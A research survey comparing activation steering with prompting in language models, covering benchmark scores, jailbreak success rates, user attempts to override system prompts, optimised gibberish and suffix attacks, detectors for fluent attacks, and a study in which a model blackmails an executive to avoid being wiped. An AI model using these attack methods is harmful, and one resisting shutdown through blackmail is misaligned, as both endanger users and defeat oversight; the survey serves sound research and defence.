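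They tested the idea more systematically by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. With the best fixed steering strength, 68.1% of tokens were Chinese. Choosing the strength for each activation so that it landed in the Chinese basin raised the share to 69.1%. On text from a different source, the same change raised it from 74.8% to 77.9%. These gains are small but consistent with the basin account. If that account is right, a prompt only has to reach the same basin as steering to have much the same effect.

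### The same effect from a different state

Two different states can have the same effect, as a single attention head shows. The head outputs a weighted average of the values stored at earlier positions. Suppose the last word of a request has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and the earlier words together have a weight of 4 and a value of 0. Adding an instruction token with a weight of 3 and a value of 6 gives an output of (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 8 = 2.5. Steering can produce the same output without the instruction by changing the last word's weight to 4 and its value to 5, since 4 × 5 / 8 = 2.5.

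Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that steering one word can match an added prompt's effect on an attention head's output if some direction changes the word's attention weight but not its value. The rest of the context must stay fixed, and the match is exact only for some of the tokens that attend to the steered word. For other tokens, the error grows the more they differ from these. A longer added prompt generally makes the match harder to preserve. Zhu and Zhu don't show that the match extends to a whole model. Their result is compatible with the theorem, because the head's output can be the same even when no prompt produces the steered word's activation.

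In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) looked for this difference between state and effect in full models. They gave Qwen and Llama models prompts with ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then tried to restore the right behaviour by editing the activation at the last token.

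The reference run copies in the activations from the correctly ordered prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. The table gives each single-layer edit's gain as a share of the reference run's gain.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the natural activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steer by the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
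| Steer at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The full-strength vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. So steering worked well without recreating the natural activation at that layer, and copying in the natural activation alone did almost nothing. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there. The natural version of the task could also be spread over several layers or positions.

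In another experiment, they found an edit that the model did treat as a new state. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed part of the activation at a written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits. The edit adds an average difference between states, so the resulting activation is unlikely to equal any natural one exactly, but the model still usually used it as the new state.

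We can't determine from behaviour alone which kind of edit we have. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large families of steering vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour, so even a perfect match in behaviour wouldn't identify a single internal state.

### A model that resists text but not steering

An attacker who can only write prompts needs one that gets a harmful answer, whatever internal state it produces. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple text-only attack on 572 harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rates.

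| Model | No attack | Text-only attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama 3 8B, latently trained | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

On most of these models, the text attack did about as well as steering. The most important exception is the last one, a version of Llama 3 8B trained with *latent adversarial training*, which perturbs activations instead of token embeddings. The text attack never worked on it, but steering succeeded on 91% of requests.

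In this case, success with steering would clearly be a poor predictor of success with a particular text attack. But Mishra and colleagues report only one text attack on the model, and a stronger one might succeed. The scoring also counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which may be why Llama 3.1 8B has a success rate of 0.397 with no attack.

The theorem doesn't explain why the latently trained model is different, because it applies equally to ordinary Llama 3 8B. Almost surely, no prompt reproduces the steered state in that model either, yet the text attack succeeded on 93% of requests. Evaluators therefore need to test text attacks separately, whether or not a prompt can reach the steered state.

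### Steering as a change of belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, treats the two methods as ways of changing the same thing. In this account, a model has a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am answering as a narcissist". Each example in the prompt adds evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, the belief that the model starts from. The log-odds of behaving according to the concept are then

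a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the steering factor, N is the number of examples, and b is the starting point without either. The constants a and γ set the strength of steering and of the examples, and α makes each extra example count for less than the one before.

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the behaviour becomes more likely than not after 36 examples, since √36 = 6 cancels b. With m = 1, steering contributes 2, so √N only has to reach 4, which takes 16 examples, and with m = 2 it only has to reach 2, which takes 4.

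Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as narcissism and moral nihilism, and up to 128 examples. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted the number of examples needed to reach the tipping point, with a correlation of 0.97.

Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fails when steering is too strong, covers only a concept and its opposite, and describes average behaviour better than individual answers. Steering had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4 mini. A good fit also doesn't prove that the model is updating beliefs. The log-odds of a yes-or-no answer are the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no", so any two interventions that each add to this difference would combine in the same way,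 whatever happened inside the model.

Mishra and colleagues object that steering and in-context learning can't be equivalent inside the model if no set of examples reproduces a steered state. But the belief in this account is a single number, while an activation contains thousands, so very different activations can correspond to the same belief. The objection is a reason not to treat the two methods as the same mechanism, but one can still be used to predict the effects of the other. In the example above, steering with m = 1 has the same effect as 20 examples, even though the resulting states differ. It is less clear whether steering could be converted into a number of examples for the latently trained Llama, because its training may have made steering and text affect refusals very differently.

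## Does steering or prompting control a model better?

Most people who want to control a model care less about its internal state than about whether its reply shows the wanted behaviour and still makes sense. Prompting has beaten steering on these measures in most direct comparisons. Steering has since closed much of the gap through better training, and it does better than prompting at a few tasks, such as keeping the model to a rule that a user is trying to override.

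### How AxBench scores a reply

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the comparison that most later work uses. It tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. It covers two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts for each layer.

For each concept, GPT-4o mini writes 72 replies that contain it, and the Gemma model writes 72 ordinary replies. The steering methods get their vectors from these examples. For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction is put before the request.

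With each method, the model then answers ten everyday requests per concept, using up to 128 tokens per answer. Each steering method is tested at 14 strengths. The best strength is chosen using five of the requests, and the method's score comes from the other five. Prompting has no strength to tune, so this procedure slightly favours steering.

A judge model gives every reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

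3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe while steering the model towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

| Reply | C | I | F | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good recipe that works the bridge in well | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A good recipe with a passing mention of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| An awkward, rambling recipe full of bridges | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
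| A jumble of words about pasta and bridges | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A good recipe with no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

The harmonic mean gives the jumbled text a score of zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it half the maximum score, so a method can't make up for incoherence by expressing the concept more strongly.

The lowest score above zero is 1, which a reply gets when all three marks are 1. A method's average is therefore an upper bound on the share of its replies that passed all three checks. If the average is 0.24, at most 24% of the replies scored above zero.

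### The first results

The table shows the main scores from January 2025. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights. Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction by making replies that contain the concept more likely, and learns to detect the concept at the same time.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
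| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

At least 76% of the replies with difference-of-means steering must have scored zero. The autoencoder features may have had almost no effect. When *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested 50 AxBench concepts with a different judge, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.17 without steering.

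The vectors did contain information about the concepts. Used as a detector, the difference of means scored 0.942 at separating text with the concept from text without it, compared with 0.929 for a language model prompted to do the same and 0.5 for guessing. Evidently, a direction that detects a concept very well can still be poor at producing it. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept even lowered their steering score slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

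As the steering factor increased, the instruction score fell steadily for every method. The concept score mostly kept rising in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, as the topic scores did in Braun and colleagues' summaries. Prompting improved far more than steering with the larger model.

### How training narrowed the gap

Some of these scores reflect how the vectors were trained more than what steering with a vector can achieve. One AxBench vector, trained to make the concept-containing replies more likely, averaged 0.026. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for the same objective but varied its strength at random during training and searched thoroughly for good settings. Their vector averaged 0.650 at the same four sites.

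Their main proposal, RePS (reference-free preference steering), also changes the objective. Each training example pairs a reply y_c that contains the concept with an ordinary reply y to the same request x. With the vector switched on, training increases

(β / |y_c|) log P(y_c | x) − (1 / |y|) log P(y | x),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Without β, this would be the difference between the two replies' average log-probabilities per token. β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model finds the concept reply much less likely than the ordinary one.

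An earlier preference method, BiPO, scores each reply relative to the unsteered model, which encourages the steered model to stay close to its usual behaviour. It averaged 0.192 at the four sites, compared with 0.720 for RePS. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that scoring replies this way limits the vector, because an unsteered model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a programming answer.

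The other half of RePS training teaches the vector to suppress the concept. It removes any positive component of the activation h along the vector v,

h − max(h·v, 0) v / ‖v‖²,

and rewards the model for preferring the ordinary reply. If v has length 1, an activation with 3 units along v ends up with none, and an activation with −1 stays as it is.

| Model and layer | Prompting | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
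| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 |

Steering with a single vector beat prompting at one layer of the smallest model. On each of the three larger models, its best score was 82% or 83% of the prompting score. The choice of layer mattered as much as the training method, as the two rows for Gemma 2 9B show. The Gemma 3 scores aren't comparable with the Gemma 2 scores, because Wu, Yu and colleagues tested the Gemma 3 models on only 100 concepts and let them answer in up to 768 tokens.

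Cleaner vectors also improve steering. A difference of means picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples, including their topics. When *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* drew about 90% of the training examples from one group of topics, the score of a vector computed from class averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The paper's method keeps only the directions in which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, and it scored 0.543 with the same skewed examples. In the main test on Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary difference of means and 1.03 for a prompt.

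*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the first learned method to beat prompting on both Gemma 2 models. It trains a small network that takes a description of the concept as input and moves the activation in three steps, instead of using a fixed vector. Each step depends on the activation's current value and on the other tokens in the text. On concepts outside its training data, the method scored 1.015 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.091.

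The lead on the smaller model is clear, since the 95% confidence interval there runs from 0.968 to 1.060. The lead of 0.022 on the larger model could be noise. The multi-step path explains only part of the result, because a single-step version still scored 0.837 on the smaller model. The amount of training data mattered more, since a version trained on 1,900 concepts instead of about 16,000 still lost to prompting.

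### Did AxBench treat autoencoders fairly?

The poor autoencoder scores drew the most criticism. AxBench took its concepts from labels that language models had written for the features of Gemma's public autoencoders. If a label is wrong, steering with that feature produces something other than the concept being scored. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledged that bad labels explain at least part of the result.

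In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled the features differently. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and rarely elsewhere. They kept the 50 best matches that also had a measurable effect on the output, and tuned the steering strength for each. At two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the features from several forums scored close to AxBench's LoRA result of about 0.6.

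Prompting still scored higher. Its scores also rose with the new labels, probably because a label like "baseball" is easier to act on than a typical automatic label. This weakens the comparison with LoRA, because LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts and might well have improved on the simpler labels too.

Better labels explain only part of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave their selected features the old automatic labels, the features still scored higher than randomly chosen ones. So the original test probably underrated autoencoders, both because features were mislabelled and because many were no use for steering. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, and recommend it more for checking what a feature does than for use in products.

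### Broad traits and exact words

The kind of concept also affects which method wins. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* with SteerEval, a benchmark that covers personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the target might be enthusiasm at the broadest level, celebratory emphasis at the middle level, and the word "hooray" at the most specific.

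The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three domains. Each score is again the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction-following and fluency scores, but on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
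| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering matches prompting at the broadest level, but when the target is an exact word or phrase, difference-of-means steering does no better than leaving the model alone. The pattern was similar on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the steering method RePS fell to about 1.0 on exact wording. Adding three examples to the prompt put prompting ahead at the broadest level too on those two models, while the two methods stayed tied on Gemma.

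One likely reason is that a steering vector applies the same push at every token. "Hooray" needs to become very likely at one point in the reply and stay unlikely everywhere else. A constant push strong enough to produce it once would tend to produce it repeatedly. Enthusiasm can affect every sentence, so a constant push suits it better.

This may explain part of prompting's lead on AxBench, where many concepts concern particular words. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces*, steering vectors also lost to prompting on AxBench but beat it on truthfulness, personality traits and emotions in all three models tested. On Gemma 2 9B, steering scored 89.4 out of 100 for expressing emotions, compared with 76.7 for prompting. However, the prompt was a single short instruction, while the vectors had settings tuned for each concept, so a carefully written prompt might close some of that gap.

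### When a user tries to override the rule

Developers often want a model to avoid a concept, and RePS vectors can suppress one when applied in reverse. Wu, Yu and colleagues compared this method with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer writes. They rewrote everyday requests so that the answer would naturally bring up the concept, and reversed the concept mark so that leaving it out earned 2. Prompting scored higher on every model, with 1.258 against 1.031 on Gemma 3 27B.

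The result reversed when the user tried to override the rule by telling the model to disregard its system prompt. This test used 20 concepts that a program can check, such as whether a reply includes a telephone number.

| Model | System prompt before the request | System prompt after the request | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

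A system prompt and a user's message are both text in the same context, so the user can contradict the system prompt, but they can't edit a steering vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that overriding the system prompt this way worked better on larger models, and suggest that models better at following instructions are also better at following an instruction to ignore earlier ones.

On smaller models, steering's advantage over prompting depended on the layer. On Gemma 2 9B, steering scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, slightly below the 0.561 for a system prompt placed before the request. Steering also had less of an advantage against a slower attack, in which the user fills the context with example exchanges that break the rule. Against this attack on Gemma 3 12B, steering held up much better than a system prompt placed before the request, but only about as well as one placed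 after it. But the model tends to reveal the contents of a system prompt placed after the request.

In these tests the system prompt was ordinary text next to the request. A model strongly trained to put a developer's instructions above a user's might keep following the system prompt longer. Steering is also an imprecise way to enforce a rule. A fixed vector makes all telephone numbers less likely, while a system prompt can forbid them but exempt the company's own helpline.

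### Side effects that AxBench doesn't measure

AxBench would miss a steering vector that made a model worse at maths or easier to jailbreak. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures eleven side effects, including losses in general knowledge, maths and truthfulness, and changes in social bias and refusals. It compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and averages each method's losses across all eleven.

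No steering method made the model express the concepts more strongly than prompting did without also doing more damage on average. This includes Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating method, which has scored higher than prompting on two AxBench subsets. On the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with damage averaging 12% of each measure's range. So steering can still be useful to someone who wants more of a concept than a prompt delivers and can accept the damage. The average weights all eleven measures equally, so a user who cares mainly about one could rank the methods differently.

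Yang, Jiang and colleagues also tested whether steering tuned on English requests still works in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall AxBench score. Difference-of-means steering kept 46%, and the network from Jin and colleagues kept 43%.

With the difference of means, the effect on the concept was as strong as in English, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58 points. The network's effect on the concept fell by more than half, from 1.06 to 0.47.

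### Models, length and judges

Most of this evidence comes from Gemma models, largely because they have public autoencoders with labelled features. SteerEval and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* extend the comparison to Llama and Qwen, but no model in any of these studies has more than 27 billion parameters. In AxBench, prompting improved more than steering did from the smaller model to the larger one, so its lead may be larger on the much bigger models of 2026.

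A limit of 128 tokens allows about one paragraph, which leaves little room for the repetition that can build up over a conversation. But longer tests don't always favour prompting. In the 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B, the share of replies that were fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the filtered vectors from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces*, but ended at 71% with the system prompt.

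Nearly all of these scores come from judge models. Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies that clearly matched the concept but got a concept score of 0. In a small trial, students gave somewhat higher marks than the judge, with no clear sign that the judge favoured one method. In a larger check reported in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces*, 23 people rated 296 replies and ranked five methods in the same order as the judge. The five did not include prompting, so the check supports the ranking of steering methods but not the comparison with prompting.

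Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, compared prompting and steering on questions with known answers, so they needed no judge model. They also avoided autoencoder labels. Each question asked which of two round objects, from a set of 46, was more like a third, either in size or in kind. An orange, for instance, is closer to a tennis ball in size and to a pumpkin in kind. On Gemma 2 9B and 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B, prompting was more accurate than difference-of-means vectors, autoencoder features, and activations copied from a prompt that demonstrated the task. They did not test trained vectors such as RePS, which have done much better than these steering methods elsewhere.

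## Is it discreteness or staying in distribution that matters?

Two less common kinds of edit can help separate the effect of discreteness from the effect of staying in distribution: real text that the model would be unlikely to write, and a vector edit that stays close to the activations that text produces. If discreteness is what helps, the unlikely text should work well and the vector edit should not. If staying in distribution is what helps, the results should be reversed.

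### Inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write a long working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often edit this text to find out which steps affect the answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the source of the new sentence matters in such edits.

In their main scenario, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It reads that an executive is about to wipe it, and other emails reveal that he is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose him. Macar and colleagues took chains of thought from this scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, and inserted a sentence that might make the model reconsider. It might express doubt, raise an ethical concern or suggest another approach. The model then continued from there. The sentences came from four sources:

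- a person, who wrote them to discourage blackmail;
- another model's chain of thought;
- the same model's chain of thought from a different run;
- the same model at that exact point, by sampling many continuations and keeping those with the intended meaning.

Only the last source, resampling, gives on-policy text. Sentences from the other three mostly had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in the best cases they stopped the behaviour completely. The pattern was similar whether the sentences were inserted at the most influential points or at random ones.

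All four kinds of sentence are ordinary text, so discreteness can't explain the difference. The table shows how the model reacted immediately after the insertion in the blackmail scenario, in percent of cases.

| Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 9.7 | 64.2 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 |
| Same model, different run | 27.6 | 10.3 | 62.0 |
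| Resampled | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 |

The model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others. But it changed its plan about equally often in all four cases, so the immediate reaction explains little of the difference in final blackmail rates. (In the whistleblowing scenario the gap was wider, with a change of plan in 87.4% of cases after resampled sentences and 70.5% to 78.5% after the others.)

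Changing the model's plan doesn't always improve it. In one example, a handwritten question about whether this was the right approach shifted the model's reasoning from the executive's passcode to using his affair against him. The model can also return to its first plan later.

### Ideas that come back

If someone deletes a sentence from a chain of thought, the model often writes the same idea again a few sentences later. It may also contradict an added sentence. Macar and colleagues call this error correction. To measure it, they count how many times they have to remove an idea before the model stops restating it. This count is the sentence's *resilience*.

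1. Cut the chain of thought just before the target sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the two are similar enough, cut the text before the new sentence and let the model continue again.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough. The resilience is the number of rounds the idea survived.

They then compare the model's final decisions when the idea never returns with its decisions when the original sentence is present. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

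Σ P_absent(a) log [P_absent(a) / P_present(a)],

summed over the possible decisions a. It is 0 if removing the idea changes nothing. With only two possible decisions, a fall in blackmail from 60% to 57% gives about 0.002, and a fall from 60% to 20% gives about 0.33.

In four open reasoning models, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds of removal, and removing them gave a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects. A test that removed each sentence only once had made all types of sentence look about equally important.

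Error correction could also explain why foreign sentences do so little. After one is inserted, the model still conditions on everything it had already written, most of which supports the old plan. A resampled sentence was generated from that same context, so the model may be less likely to disregard it. Counting how often the model returns to its old plan after each kind of insertion would test this.

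### Natural wording or relevant content?

A model's input is only tokens, so the same sentence in the same place has the same effect whoever wrote it. The advantage of resampled sentences must therefore come from their words, which may be closer to the model's usual style or more relevant to its preceding reasoning.

The published examples suggest that relevance plays a part. Typical foreign sentences were "But I'm not sure" and "So maybe a different approach". One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", isn't much more detailed, but it came right after the model had guessed that a third person might have the passcode, and it expressed doubt about that specific guess. Macar and colleagues matched the sentences by broad meaning, such as doubt, but not by what the doubt was about. The foreign sentences are ordinary English that is out of place in this particular chain of thought,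 which is a much milder departure from the distribution than gibberish.

In another test, an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities wrote the sentences, but they were still less effective than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues take this to mean that matching the model's distribution matters more than the raw probability of the tokens. Relevance could also explain the result, since a very probable sentence can still be vague.

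Their tests on mathematics problems partly reversed the result. Resampled sentences had no immediate effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones, and handwritten sentences changed the model's approach more often (64.7% against 55.1%). Resampled sentences still had the highest average score on a separate measure of effect size, at 3.84 out of 5 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. For example, a suggestion to check the last step makes sense after almost any step. If resampled sentences worked better mainly because they sound like the model, handwritten sentences should have been at the same disadvantage in mathematics.

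Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) later varied style and content separately in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text into the model's reply that argued for one of the options. For all eight models, the odds of abandoning the inserted position were 6.5 to 32 times as high when it opposed the model's usual answer as when it agreed.

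In controlled tests, an unfamiliar style in an inserted passage mainly affected whether the model said, when asked, that someone else had supplied it. Whether the model went back to its usual answer depended mainly on whether the passage conflicted with its preferences. If this also holds in the blackmail scenario, style is probably not the main reason a handwritten sentence fails there. But the tasks are quite different, and the passages in the controlled tests were longer than one sentence.

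Models also seem to detect odd content more easily than odd wording. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four open reasoning models that their reasoning might have been changed. The models detected changes only slightly better than chance, and often no better than chance even when all of their reasoning had been replaced with another model's. When they were told that one step was an irrelevant insertion, they identified it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but they identified a paraphrased step in only a few percent.

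A model that doesn't report a change may still react to it. When Wang and colleagues inserted opposing text in a passage marked as reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference 48.6% of the time. In about half of those cases, it still identified the inserted text as its own.

### Gibberish that works

Optimised gibberish is much further from ordinary text than any of these sentences. Most suffix attacks leave the harmful request readable. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, removed the request, so the whole input was gibberish. Their search changed one token at a time at random and kept a change if it made a chosen harmful opening more likely.

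It succeeded for 52% of the target openings on Gemma 7B, 62% on Llama 2 7B, 64% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 90% on Mistral 7B. Success required top marks from a judge model for both harmfulness and coherence. The judge scored replies from the whole search and counted the best one, which inflates these rates. Still, many of the replies were coherent even though the inputs had far higher perplexity than natural text, so text can be far out of distribution without making a model incoherent.

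The search was harder without a readable request. Successful runs needed 18,000 to 49,000 evaluations on average, depending on the model. Rando and Vaiter note that a similar random search in earlier work reached 100% success with far fewer evaluations when it could add a suffix to a carefully written prompt.

Strings like these have more structure than they seem to. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reports that optimised gibberish is more predictable from one token to the next than random tokens, though less so than natural prompts. Gibberish meant to produce text from Wikipedia often contained pieces of the word "Wikipedia", even though that word did not appear in the target text. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023) found unintelligible prompts that had much the same effect as particular readable ones, and the unintelligible prompts also worked on other models.

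We can estimate how much unnatural wording lowers accuracy from an experiment by Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They turned short passages into gibberish by searching for strings that two 7-billion-parameter models could translate back into the original. Other models then read the gibberish and answered ordinary questions about it. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

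| Version of the passage | Made-up facts | Simple maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 98 | 88 |
| Optimised gibberish | 80 | 54 |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54 | 27 |

All three versions are discrete, and the first two are supposed to mean the same thing. Leaving the distribution lowered scores by 18 percentage points on the facts and 34 on the maths problems. Some of this drop may come from details that the search failed to preserve. The gibberish also kept many of the original keywords, so it was not entirely foreign to the models.

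### Detecting gibberish

The strings from Rando and Vaiter's search and natural text have clearly separate ranges of perplexity, so a simple filter could probably catch most of the strings. Newer attacks avoid such filters by also optimising for fluency. For *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a test from 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, choosing harmless prompts with the same range of perplexity as three kinds of fluent attack. As intended, perplexity over the whole prompt gave detection scores of 0.46 to 0.51, about the same as guessing (0.5).

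Their detector tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token as it reads. It measures the uncertainty at each token t as Z_t, in robust standard deviations above its typical value in the system prompt, and keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t).

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 6, six slightly uncertain tokens in a row (Z = 1) trigger the alarm, but one very uncertain token (Z = 4) doesn't if the next few are less uncertain than average. The method scored 0.82 to 0.91 across six models. The best perplexity measure over short windows of text scored 0.77 to 0.91, so the method's advantage was small on some models, and on one the perplexity measure did better.

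A running total of how improbable each token is did even better on Llama 2 7B, scoring 0.92 compared to 0.88 for uncertainty. Ordinary perplexity therefore seems to be weak on these attacks because it averages over tokens, which hides a long run of slightly unusual ones. A prompt with normal perplexity can still be out of distribution by another measure.

### What a suffix does to the activations

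Gibberish suffixes don't transfer reliably. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG on four models, making 100 suffixes per model for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried them on the other requests. Transfer was common on Qwen 2.5 3B and much rarer on Llama 3.2 1B. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes made on Llama worked better on Qwen than those made on Qwen did on Llama.

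The similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in transfer. A much better predictor was how far the suffix moved the activation away from the refusal direction v, a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests:

push = a_request · v − a_request+suffix · v.

Successful suffixes seem to work partly the same way as steering against refusals, even though they consist entirely of tokens. Movement in other directions mattered less, and its importance varied between models.

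### Training a vector edit to copy a prompt

A vector edit can also aim for a state that text is known to produce. Heyman and Vandeputte prompt a model to show some trait, then run the model on its own reply twice, with and without the instruction in the prompt. The difference between the two activations at each token is the shift the instruction caused.

The shift tends to be largest at the ends of sentences and where the reply could turn towards or away from the trait. To imitate this pattern, the method learns a direction z at each layer and a rule for how strongly to push:

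h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z.

The method learns w, b and z during training, while the user chooses the overall strength α. If b = −2 and α = 1, an activation with w·h = 5 gets a push of 3 along z, and one with w·h = 1 gets none. Training minimises the squared difference between the steered and prompted activations, summed over all layers. For personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte first discard replies that are incoherent or lack the trait, so the method learns only from prompts that worked.

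They then adjusted each method's strength until its replies were as coherent as prompted ones, and compared the results. The table gives average scores out of 100 for how strongly the replies showed three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up).

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
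| Copying the prompt, one layer, varying push | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Copying the prompt, all layers, constant push | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Copying the prompt, all layers, varying push | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Vector edits can match a prompt without reducing coherence more than the prompt does. When the method steered at every layer, a constant push did about as well as one that varied from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the constant push to the appropriate tokens.

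On AxBench, they also tried a second way of training. It makes the wanted reply more likely but ignores the prompted activations. These are the scores for steering at all layers:

| Method | Training target | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Varying push | Prompted activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Varying push | Reply text only | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| Constant push | Prompted activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |
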